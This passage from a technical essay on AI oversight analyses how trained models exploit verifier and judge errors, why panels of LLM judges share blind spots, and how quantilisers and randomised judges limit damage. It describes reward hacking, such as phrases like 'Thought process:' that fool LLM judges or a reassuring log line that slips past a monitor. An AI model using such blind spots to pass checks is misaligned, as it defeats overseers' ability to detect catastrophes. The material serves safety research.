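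Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each of these wrong answers on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model reached an accuracy of 97.4%. When the verifier accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average over ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%, and accuracy reached only 84.0%. With larger training steps, the share rose in all ten runs.

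All the problems share the network's parameters, which explains the effect. A problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and a problem that rejects it makes it less likely everywhere. In a simplified version of their analysis, the influence of the other problems makes the answer more likely if

u > V,

where V is the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and u is the share of the wrong answer's probability that falls on problems where it works. (The full version also weights each problem by how strongly it affects the others.) The miss rate doesn't appear in the condition. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate parameters, sharing no longer mattered.

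For catastrophes, this suggests that a judge's most dangerous misses are those that one habit can trigger in many situations, such as writing a reassuring phrase in a log. If the judge misses a behaviour only at one unusual street corner, training may still remove it, because the same behaviour is penalised everywhere else. The choice of which errors to fix also matters. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

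### A judge that gets worse during training

With the "python" verifier, m starts as the share of wrong answers that happen to contain the word and ends near 1, even though the verifier stays the same.

Judges that are language models can get worse in less obvious ways. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings kept rising. These results don't prove that the model was exploiting the judge, because each comes from one run and the judge's ratings and the true scores cover different problems.

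Gupta and Joshi collect other signs of drift. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a judge without a reference answer missed 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. In another, a judge scored medical answers against a checklist during training. Of the items it newly marked as satisfied, the share that were not satisfied rose from 39% at first to 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, but they note that evidence of drift in judges with a reference answer is still limited.

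### The missing theory of exploitable errors

For random errors, J predicts the direction of learning and roughly its speed. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi called the lack of anything similar for exploitable errors the field's largest gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin had filled part of that gap a month earlier in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026).

They assume that the verifier raises no false alarms and ask when h, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, increases. Let C, W and R be the directions in the space of the model's parameters that most increase the (log) probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then h increases exactly when

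(W − C)·(C − R) + h|W − C|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors can therefore lead to more accepted errors unless the first term is negative enough to prevent it.

Moya and colleagues also prove that designers can't detect this from the verdicts alone. If two worlds differ only in which accepted answers are correct, training produces the same record in both, as in Everitt and colleagues' argument about mirror worlds. So no adjustment based on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to push the model away from known errors without making correct answers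 less likely. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell under ordinary training and rose with this correction, even though the audits covered only some of the answers.

The condition on h describes a single moment in training and doesn't predict where training will end. Designers also can't check it without knowing which accepted answers are wrong. The condition of Li and colleagues doesn't predict the final share of accepted errors either.

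*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. The direction of a verifier's errors and how often it preferred the worse of two answers together predicted which of four outcomes a run would have.

A guarantee would need a theorem that bounds the miss rate at the end of training using what designers can measure beforehand, such as how common a trigger is, how strongly it correlates with correct answers and how many situations it works in. Until someone proves one, designers can calculate how many extra verdicts make up for a random miss rate of 20%, but they can't do the same calculation for a single phrase that always gets past the judge.

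## Using several judges

If one phrase always gets past a judge, one remedy is to add a second judge that the phrase doesn't fool. Extra judges help much more if their errors are independent than if they tend to miss the same catastrophes.

### Voting rules for independent judges

Suppose k judges read a history separately. Each has the same miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, and an error by one judge makes an error by another no more likely. Designers need a rule that turns the k verdicts into one:

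- **Flag if any judge flags.** The panel misses a catastrophe only if all k judges miss it, which has probability m^k. It raises a false alarm unless every judge accepts the history, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)^k.
- **Flag if a majority flags.** The panel misses a catastrophe if more than half of the judges do. With five judges, the probability is 10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵, because there are ten ways to choose three judges who miss and five ways to choose four. Replacing m with f gives the false-alarm rate.
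- **Flag only if all judges flag.** A single miss is now enough to let a catastrophe through, so the miss rate is 1 − (1 − m)^k and the false-alarm rate is f^k.

With m = 0.1 and f = 0.01, five judges give these results. The table also includes a rule between "any" and "majority", under which two flags are enough:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 1% | 0.890 |
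| Any of five | 0.001% | 4.9% | 0.951 |
| At least two of five | 0.046% | 0.098% | 0.999 |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 0.001% | 0.991 |
| All five | 41% | 0.00000001% | 0.590 |

In a million acceptable histories, the "any" rule raises about 49,000 false alarms, the "at least two" rule about 980, and the "majority" rule about 10. Requiring all five judges to agree is a bad rule for detecting catastrophes because it misses four times as many as one judge would.

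If the hardening loop uses the "any" rule and each judge always gives the same verdict on the same history, the panel flags every history that at least one judge flags. Its blind spot therefore contains only the histories in every judge's blind spot. But the panel also raises every judge's false alarms, which makes it more likely that no policy can pass.

### How many judges a target needs

Under the "any" rule, a panel reaches a target miss rate when m^k is at or below the target, which takes at least ln(target)/ln(m) judges. The other rules need more judges but raise fewer false alarms. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.01 again, the numbers of judges and the resulting false-alarm rates are:

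| Target miss rate | Any | At least two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 judges (2.0%) | 4 judges (0.06%) | 5 judges (0.001%) |
| 0.1% | 3 judges (3.0%) | 5 judges (0.1%) | 9 judges (0.000001%) |
| One in a million | 6 judges (5.9%) | 8 judges (0.27%) | 23 judges (practically zero) |

Two extra judges therefore buy a large reduction in false alarms, from 5.9% to 0.27%, at the strictest target.

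Even poor judges can reach that target under the "any" rule. If each misses half of all catastrophes, 20 judges together miss fewer than one in a million, with a combined false-alarm rate of 18%. A majority vote among such judges misses at least 50% of catastrophes, however many judges there are.

### More than 2q views of the same state

These calculations assume that each judge has a fixed chance of error. Everitt and colleagues proved a result that needs no error probabilities, only a limit on how many sources can be wrong. They changed the corrupt reward Markov decision process so that an agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is really worth anything.

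In this version, called decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′ each time it visits a state s, though the report may be blank. Any report from a corrupt state may be false, but reports from other states never are. As before, at most q states are corrupt, the designers know some states to be safe, and the agent can reach every state from every other.

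The theorem states that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can see the reward of each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. The proof has three steps:

1. If a safe state gives a report on s′, that report is true by assumption.
2. Otherwise, suppose that n states give reports on s′, with n greater than 2q. At most q of these reports are false, so at least n − q are true, which is more than q. The true reports all agree, because s′ has only one true reward. Any false value can appear in at most q reports, so the most common value is the true one.
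3. An agent that moves at random eventually visits every state and receives every available report.

The time bound in the third step is very loose. It is 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart. For a grid of 25 tiles with four possible moves, the bound is about two quadrillion steps, although a random walk would typically need only thousands.

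With exactly 2q reports, the vote can fail, because if q states report a reward of 0 and the other q report 1, either group could be the corrupt one. Fewer reports may still be enough if they agree, because q + 1 matching reports must include a true one. That is why two matching views were enough in the earlier two-state example. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent can often use fewer reports by excluding states it has already found to give false ones. For example, if q = 2 and one of four observers has been wrong elsewhere, only one of the remaining three can be corrupt, so their majority is right.

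By the same argument, if at most q judges are wrong about any history, a majority vote of 2q + 1 judges makes no mistakes of either kind. Designers who care only about missed catastrophes need only q + 1 judges and the "any" rule, since at least one judge will then recognise each catastrophe. For q = 4, they need five judges instead of nine.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent observes from, not on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors, but suggest different assumptions for supervisors who misjudge. A panel of k judges satisfies the theorem's assumption if one judge reads a damaged log while the others read good ones, but not if a catastrophe is hard for every judge to recognise, because all k may then be wrong at once.

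### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Differences in how hard catastrophes are to recognise are enough to invalidate the calculation that assumes independence. Suppose that a tenth of catastrophes are hard to recognise, and that each judge misses 60% of these and 4.4% of the others, so m is still 0.1. Suppose also that the judges err independently on any particular history.

Five judges under the "any" rule then miss 0.78% of catastrophes, nearly 800 times the 0.001% in the first table. Adding judges still helps under this rule, and 20 would miss about four catastrophes in a million. Under a majority vote, five judges miss 6.9% instead of 0.86%, and adding more raises the miss rate. Each judge misses a hard catastrophe more often than not, so a majority vote among very many judges misses almost all of the hard ones, and its overall miss rate approaches 10%, the same as a single judge's.

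If all the judges share a blind spot, the "any" rule also stops improving. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, models joint failures as a mixture of shared and independent errors. Applied to catastrophes, a share s lies in every judge's blind spot, and each judge independently misses a share a of the rest. The probability that all k judges miss a catastrophe is then

s + (1 − s)a^k.

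The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first doesn't. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.01, five judges miss just over 1% of catastrophes, about a thousand times as many as five independent judges would. A hundred judges would still miss at least 1%.

Asking one judge several times has the same limit, because repetition doesn't remove persistent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between a model's repeated scores for the same essay, the only differences that repetition averages out, accounted for 7.8% of the total variance. Differences in how strict the models were accounted for 16.7%, and differences in how individual models reacted to individual essays accounted for 14.3%.

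Using several models didn't fully solve the problem either. Eleven of the twelve scored lower than the human reference, so the average across all twelve would still be about 88 points too low.

A judge can also be highly repeatable and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the models tested, at 0.992, but also one of the strongest tendencies to choose an answer because of its position on the page.

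### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced this question long before language models, and some proposed having several teams write the same safety-critical program independently and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in 1984. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

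Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Having programmers at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 tests and one from California on 936. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325.

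The programmers had made similar mistakes in reasoning. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0° if that point is at one end and 180° if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

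Their result shows that a calculation that assumes independence can greatly overstate reliability. They caution that the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't show that voting is useless. It comes from only 27 small programs written by students, so the effect's existence is more certain than its size.

### Effective votes

One number can summarise how much correlated judges add. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The average of k errors then has variance

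σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

With n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The number of effective votes is k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any ρ above zero, it can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

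*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes.

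All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong answer, so the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs on which it was unanimous, compared with a predicted 0.02%. Unanimity is far from proof that an answer is correct, but it is still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the other pairs.

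Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Kohli addressed this by looking only at the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and still found just 2.7 effective votes. The number of effective votes was also close to two on a test of choosing the better answer to a question. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

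Human judges appear to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on such tasks, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

These models are no longer the most capable, but other tests have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards what only a minority of models know. The "any" rule would use it, but would also act on every judge's false alarms.

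Chen's measurements show why sampling one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for using different models as judges. The errors of repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar quality. Nine samples from one model would therefore be worth about 1.2 independent votes, while verdicts from nine different models would be worth about 2.1.

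### Why correlation can hide the worst case

The number of effective votes describes the variance of an average and is a poor guide to how often every judge misses the same catastrophe. In the example with a shared blind spot of 1%, the correlation between two judges is only 0.09, and five judges have 3.7 effective votes. If we treated them as 3.7 independent judges, we would predict a miss rate of about 0.02% under the "any" rule, but the true rate is 1%.

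Chen proves that for three or more judges, individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three judges each miss half of all catastrophes, and every pair is uncorrelated. If they err independently, all three miss one catastrophe in eight. Now suppose that either exactly one judge or all three miss each catastrophe, with the four possible patterns equally likely. Each judge still misses half and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three miss one in four. The error rates and correlations are also the same if either no judge or exactly two miss each catastrophe, again with four equally likely patterns, but then they never all miss the same one.

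Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, the models all failed on ten. These counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a judge looking for an unknown fault in a long history has no list of options either, so the higher figures are probably the better guide.

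### Correcting for what judges share

If designers could separate the judges' shared biases from their knowledge, they could weight the votes better. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to do this without knowing any correct answers. They assume that each judge's score reflects both the true quality of an answer and hidden influences that also affect other judges, such as a preference for long answers.

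CARE first estimates which judges' scores move together. It separates direct links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel, which it attributes to hidden factors. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality, on the assumption that quality affects all judges more than any bias does. It then weights the judges by how closely they follow that factor. One version, CARE-SVD, uses only relations between pairs of scores. Another, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups and also uses relations among all three. This identifies the factors with less ambiguity, but requires the groups to be independent once the hidden factors are known.

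Zhao and colleagues tested both on 12 data sets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six data sets with numerical scores. The largest reduction in error they report, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. Relative to averaging the scores, the reduction on the same data was 9%, and it ranged from 5% to 33% across the six.

The results on yes-or-no and preference questions were less consistent. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of six data sets, while CARE-Tensor did better on all six. On the data set about choosing the safer of two answers, CARE-Tensor raised accuracy from 69.8% to 73.1%, but an older method that models each judge's reliability reached 73.5%. These tests compared CARE only with other ways of combining votes, so they don't show whether it beats the best single judge.

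A further test is closer to the problem of missed catastrophes. The judges saw worthless answers made up of phrases known to fool language models, like those in the last section:

| Worthless answer | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted by CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 67.4% | 0% |
| "Solution" | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| "Step by step" | 57.1% | 39.2% |

CARE-Tensor eliminated acceptance of two of the six phrases or symbols tested, but it still accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

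Kohli found that older correction methods helped less. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error patterns from the votes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Weighting the judges by their correlations recovered 21% on one data set but did worse than a majority vote on another.

No method can recover everything from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with an argument much like Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds. Suppose every judge overrates a certain kind of answer by the same amount. The scores would be identical if those answers really were that much better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. CARE avoids this limit by assuming that quality is the strongest shared factor, or by using a small set of human ratings to identify it. If the strongest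 shared factor is a bias toward long answers, CARE will by default treat length as quality.

A learner that searches for high scores makes the shared part more important. Suppose it writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that, if large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, the panel overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

√(2v ln K),

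apart from any fixed offset that affects all answers to the same prompt. Here v is the variance of the panel's average error, which equals the variance of the shared error plus the variance of the individual errors divided by the number of judges. Take a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.1, individual errors with one of 0.3, and 1,000 answers. The bound is 1.18 with one judge and 0.53 with nine, but no number of judges can bring it below 0.37.

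### Making judges fail differently

Choosing judges with different weaknesses can help more than refining how their votes are combined. One danger is a judge that resembles the system it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

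Judges also need separate sources of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three reviewers who decided on unsafe tasks by majority vote. A shared fault in what the reviewers observed raised the panel's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%. For a self-driving car, a judge that reads the car's log and one that watches street-camera footage are less likely to share such a fault than two different models that read the same log. Everitt and colleagues likewise recommend combining different kinds of evidence, such as direct rewards, other people's behaviour, and evaluations made in a safe place.

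The only direct way to check the panel's miss rate is to show all the judges catastrophes that designers already know about and count the ones that every judge misses. If the judges were independent, a few hundred examples would be enough to measure each judge's miss rate, m = 0.1, fairly well, and m^5 would give the panel's miss rate of one in 100,000. Without assuming independence, designers would need about 300,000 known catastrophes, each flagged by at least one judge, to show with 95% confidence that the panel's miss rate is no higher than that.

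## Randomising the policy or the questions put to the judge

A panel of judges can't protect against a catastrophe that every judge accepts. An agent exploits such an error by returning to it repeatedly, so designers can also limit the damage by randomising which option the agent takes, which judge reviews a history, or which questions a judge has to answer.

### The quantiliser

A maximiser takes the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed a more cautious agent, the quantiliser, which picks at random among the best-scoring options. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a maximiser told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

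A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which assigns probability γ(a) to each option a. The options might be actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantiliser ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction θ of the probability, and samples from the options it kept in proportion to γ.

Suppose each option also has a cost c(a), never negative, that the score leaves out. Taylor proved that the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/θ times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. The proof is short. Drawing from only a fraction θ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each option there by 1/θ, and every other option gets probability zero. The quantiliser's probability P(a) therefore satisfies

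P(a) ≤ γ(a)/θ.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/θ) Σ γ(a)c(a).

If a catastrophe has cost 1 and anything else has cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. So if the base distribution leads to a catastrophe with probability β, the quantiliser does so with probability at most β/θ. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds for any judge, even if an adversary chooses which catastrophes it misses. False alarms don't affect the bound either, but they can lower the reward by pushing acceptable options out of the top fraction.

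In the earlier example where searching 1,000 histories raised the share of missed catastrophes from 0.1% to 63%, a quantiliser with θ = 0.1 would keep that share to 1% or less. With θ = 0.001 the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The hidden cost might fall on any single option, so a rule that keeps within the factor 1/θ for every possible cost must give each option a probability of at most γ(a)/θ. Under that cap, a rule maximises the expected score by giving the highest-scoring options their maximum probability first, as the quantiliser does.

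### What the base distribution has to supply

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. If so, the failures missing from the reward function are rare in the teacher's behaviour, and β is small.

β has to be very small if the agent acts many times. With θ = 0.01, meeting the earlier target of a 1% risk over a million episodes requires β to be at most about one in ten billion.

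Repetition causes a further problem when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a trader makes a large sale on 10% of days, and six such days in a row crash the market. The trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash in any given six days. If large sales always score highest, a quantiliser with θ = 0.1 makes one every day, so the crash is certain. Each day's choice stays within the factor-of-10 limit, but over six days the factors multiply to a million. Quantilising whole six-day plans would keep the risk to at most one in 100,000, but the agent would have to choose among complete plans.

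*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this difficulty by assuming, in effect, that costs at different steps add up. It then gives an algorithm that computes the policy for a Markov decision process in polynomial time. Designers who use this algorithm have to be sure that no catastrophe depends on a pattern across steps.

Developers of language models use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one a learned judge scores highest. Each answer has probability β of being catastrophic, so the chosen answer is catastrophic with probability at most Nβ, and N corresponds to 1/θ. Some earlier work limits the damage by keeping the choice close to the model's ordinary behaviour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the judge's scores more pessimistic.

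### One corrupt state in a thousand

Everitt and colleagues applied Taylor's idea to their corrupt reward Markov decision process. Their quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They prove a bound on its regret under their earlier assumptions that at most q states are corrupt and the environment is easy. Let |S| be the number of states, and suppose that any of them might be corrupt.

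1. Good states are plentiful, so the agent has at least (1 − δ)|S| states to pick from.
2. At most q of these are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most q/((1 − δ)|S|).
3. Any other state in the group has a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
4. This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where it equals (1 − √(q/|S|))². No policy can earn more than 1 per step.

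The average regret is therefore at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

(Corruption can also make a good state look bad, so that it drops out of the group in step 1. But that leaves fewer corrupt states that could look better than they are, and the limit in step 2 still holds.)

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the square root of that fraction is about 0.032, the threshold δ is 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The agents that settled on a favourite could lose nearly 1 per step under the same conditions.

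But the probability in step 2 is also 0.032, so the agent may have a 3.2% chance of settling in a corrupt state. This is Taylor's bound again, since a uniform choice among all states would pick a corrupt one 0.1% of the time, and restricting the choice to the top 1/32 can multiply that by 32. For an agent that collects reward, a 3.2% chance of earning nothing is a small loss. But if the corrupt state is a missed catastrophe, about 32 of every 1,000 such agents could cause it.

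Designers can reduce this chance by lowering the threshold:

| Threshold δ | Chance of a corrupt state, at most | Average regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.50 |

Thresholds of 0.99 and 0.9 have the same regret bound, but the higher one allows ten times the risk, so regret alone is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. No threshold guarantees a risk below 0.1%, which is the risk of a completely random choice. At the threshold with the lowest regret bound, keeping the risk to one in a million would require that at most one state in a trillion be corrupt.

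In the grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones, Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. An agent that picked each of the five tiles equally often, including the corrupt one, would average 0.72. With a single good tile, the quantilising agent averaged only 0.05 to 0.38.

### Why other kinds of randomness don't earn the bound

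Many learning algorithms already make some random choices. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most, but sometimes picks one at random. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions it values more. Both randomise over actions, and many actions may lead to the same outcome.

Suppose that one of 100 actions leads to an honest state worth 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. Both agents prefer the 99 actions, and even a completely random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, so both agents lose close to 0.99 per step. The quantilising agent chooses each state with equal probability, so it loses about half as much.

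The same problem arises when an agent can't stay in one state and must choose among whole policies. If one corrupt state is easy to reach, the best-looking policies may all collect their reward there. In Everitt and colleagues' general version, the agent therefore chooses among policies that get substantial reward from separate sets of states. It prefers policies that draw on larger sets, since a few corrupt states can't spoil all of such a policy's reward. They consider this version impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state.

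Some ways of cheating are easier to avoid than others. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of its score and choose among many winning policies. An agent that takes control of its own reward signal may get far more reward than it could by doing its task, so avoiding this kind of cheating would mean giving up much more observed reward.

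### Drawing on several models when some are unsafe

Designers may have several models that could serve as a base distribution without knowing which are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for this case. They are concerned with harm that no judge can recognise from the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Given k models, of which s should be safe, the algorithm repeats these steps up to R times:

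1. Pick a model at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Compute the probability with which each of the k models would produce y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains. Step 1 produces y with a probability equal to the average of all k numbers, so one round returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest. That is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful outputs and R rounds shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R = 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, however unsafe the other models are.

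Like the quantiliser, this algorithm limits how likely any single output can become. In exchange, it abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures how much the models' outputs overlap. For R = 10, the algorithm abstains about 3% of the time if Z = 0.3 but 90% of the time if Z = 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. Neither version helps if every model produces the same harmful output, which can happen because some prompts get past the safety training of many models at once.

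### Drawing the judge at random

Suppose there are three kinds of catastrophe and three judges, each of which misses a different kind. An agent that knows which judge it faces can cause the kind that judge misses. If the designers draw the judge at random after the agent has acted, they catch each kind with probability 2/3.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to any finite pool of judges. In the relevant game, the designers choose a judge, an opponent chooses a catastrophic history, and the designers win if the judge flags it. Both sides may randomise. By the theorem, the highest winning probability the designers can guarantee equals the lowest the opponent can hold them to. If, for every mixture of catastrophic histories, some judge in the pool flags a history drawn from that mixture with probability at least p, then the opponent can't hold the designers below p. A single mixture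 of judges therefore flags every catastrophic history with probability at least p.

If the designers draw k judges independently from that mixture and flag a history when any of them does, they catch each catastrophe with probability at least

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2/3 and five draws, this is 99.6%. The similar formula for a fixed panel assumed that the judges err independently. This one holds even if the judges' errors are strongly correlated, because the draws are independent.

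In this small example it would be easier to ask all three judges, since together they miss nothing. Random draws save work when the pool is large, and designers can sometimes fix the draws in advance. With a million catastrophic histories and p = 0.5, a random panel of 20 judges misses on average 1,000,000 × 0.5^20, or about 0.95 histories. Since the average is below one, at least one panel misses none. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses a related argument to replace a randomised classifier with a majority vote over fixed draws. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

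Drawing the judge at random for each history may also help during training, because exploiting any one judge's blind spot then works only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues' models didn't exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

### False alarms and shared blind spots among random judges

Each extra draw also adds false alarms, as an extra judge does under the "any" rule, so five draws with f = 0.01 can flag up to 4.9% of acceptable histories. The rate f may itself be high, because the argument above doesn't account for false alarms, and a judge that flags everything has p = 1.

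To avoid this, designers can let the opponent choose acceptable histories too, and count every correct verdict as a win. If they can still guarantee a winning probability p above 1/2, the majority of k draws is wrong about any history with probability at most

e^(−2k(p − 1/2)²).

For p = 0.75, this falls below one in a million with 111 draws.

Randomising doesn't help if all the judges share a blind spot. The opponent can then choose a history from it every time, so p = 0, even if such histories are rare in practice. It may also be hard to determine p. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) studies an attacker who randomises against a finite pool of classifiers, and proves that checking whether the pool can withstand every such attack is NP-hard.

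Experience with image classifiers shows how much shared weaknesses matter. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one against an attacker who alters the images. Their randomised defence classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a standard defence. But in 2022, two groups broke the randomised defence with stronger attacks.

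Members of one of those groups then worked out when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool the first and the second classifier. Let b be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same alteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that tossing a fair coin between the two gives an error rate under attack of

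(r₁ + r₂ − b)/2.

Tossing a coin between the two classifiers is better than using the more accurate one alone exactly when b is greater than the difference between r₁ and r₂. If both rates are 40%, the coin toss leaves the error at 40% when b = 0 and lowers it to 20% when b = 40%. In practice b is rarely large, because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools the other. Pinot and colleagues' method also paired a classifier with one that an attacker could fool on every image, so the difference between r₁ and r₂ was large.

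### Asking about random points on a line

When a single judge's errors never change, designers can sometimes correct them by asking it different questions. This technique, called random self-reduction, works when a known rule connects the right answers to different questions.

Take the function f(x) = x² on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps around, so that 101 counts as 0. A judge reports f(x) but is wrong for a few inputs, including 7. Every polynomial of degree 2 satisfies

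f(x) = 3f(x + u) − 3f(x + 2u) + f(x + 3u).

To find f(7), designers draw u at random, say u = 20, and ask the judge about 27, 47 and 67 instead of 7. The judge answers 22, 88 and 45. The formula gives 66 − 264 + 45 = −153, which wraps around to 49, the correct value of f(7).

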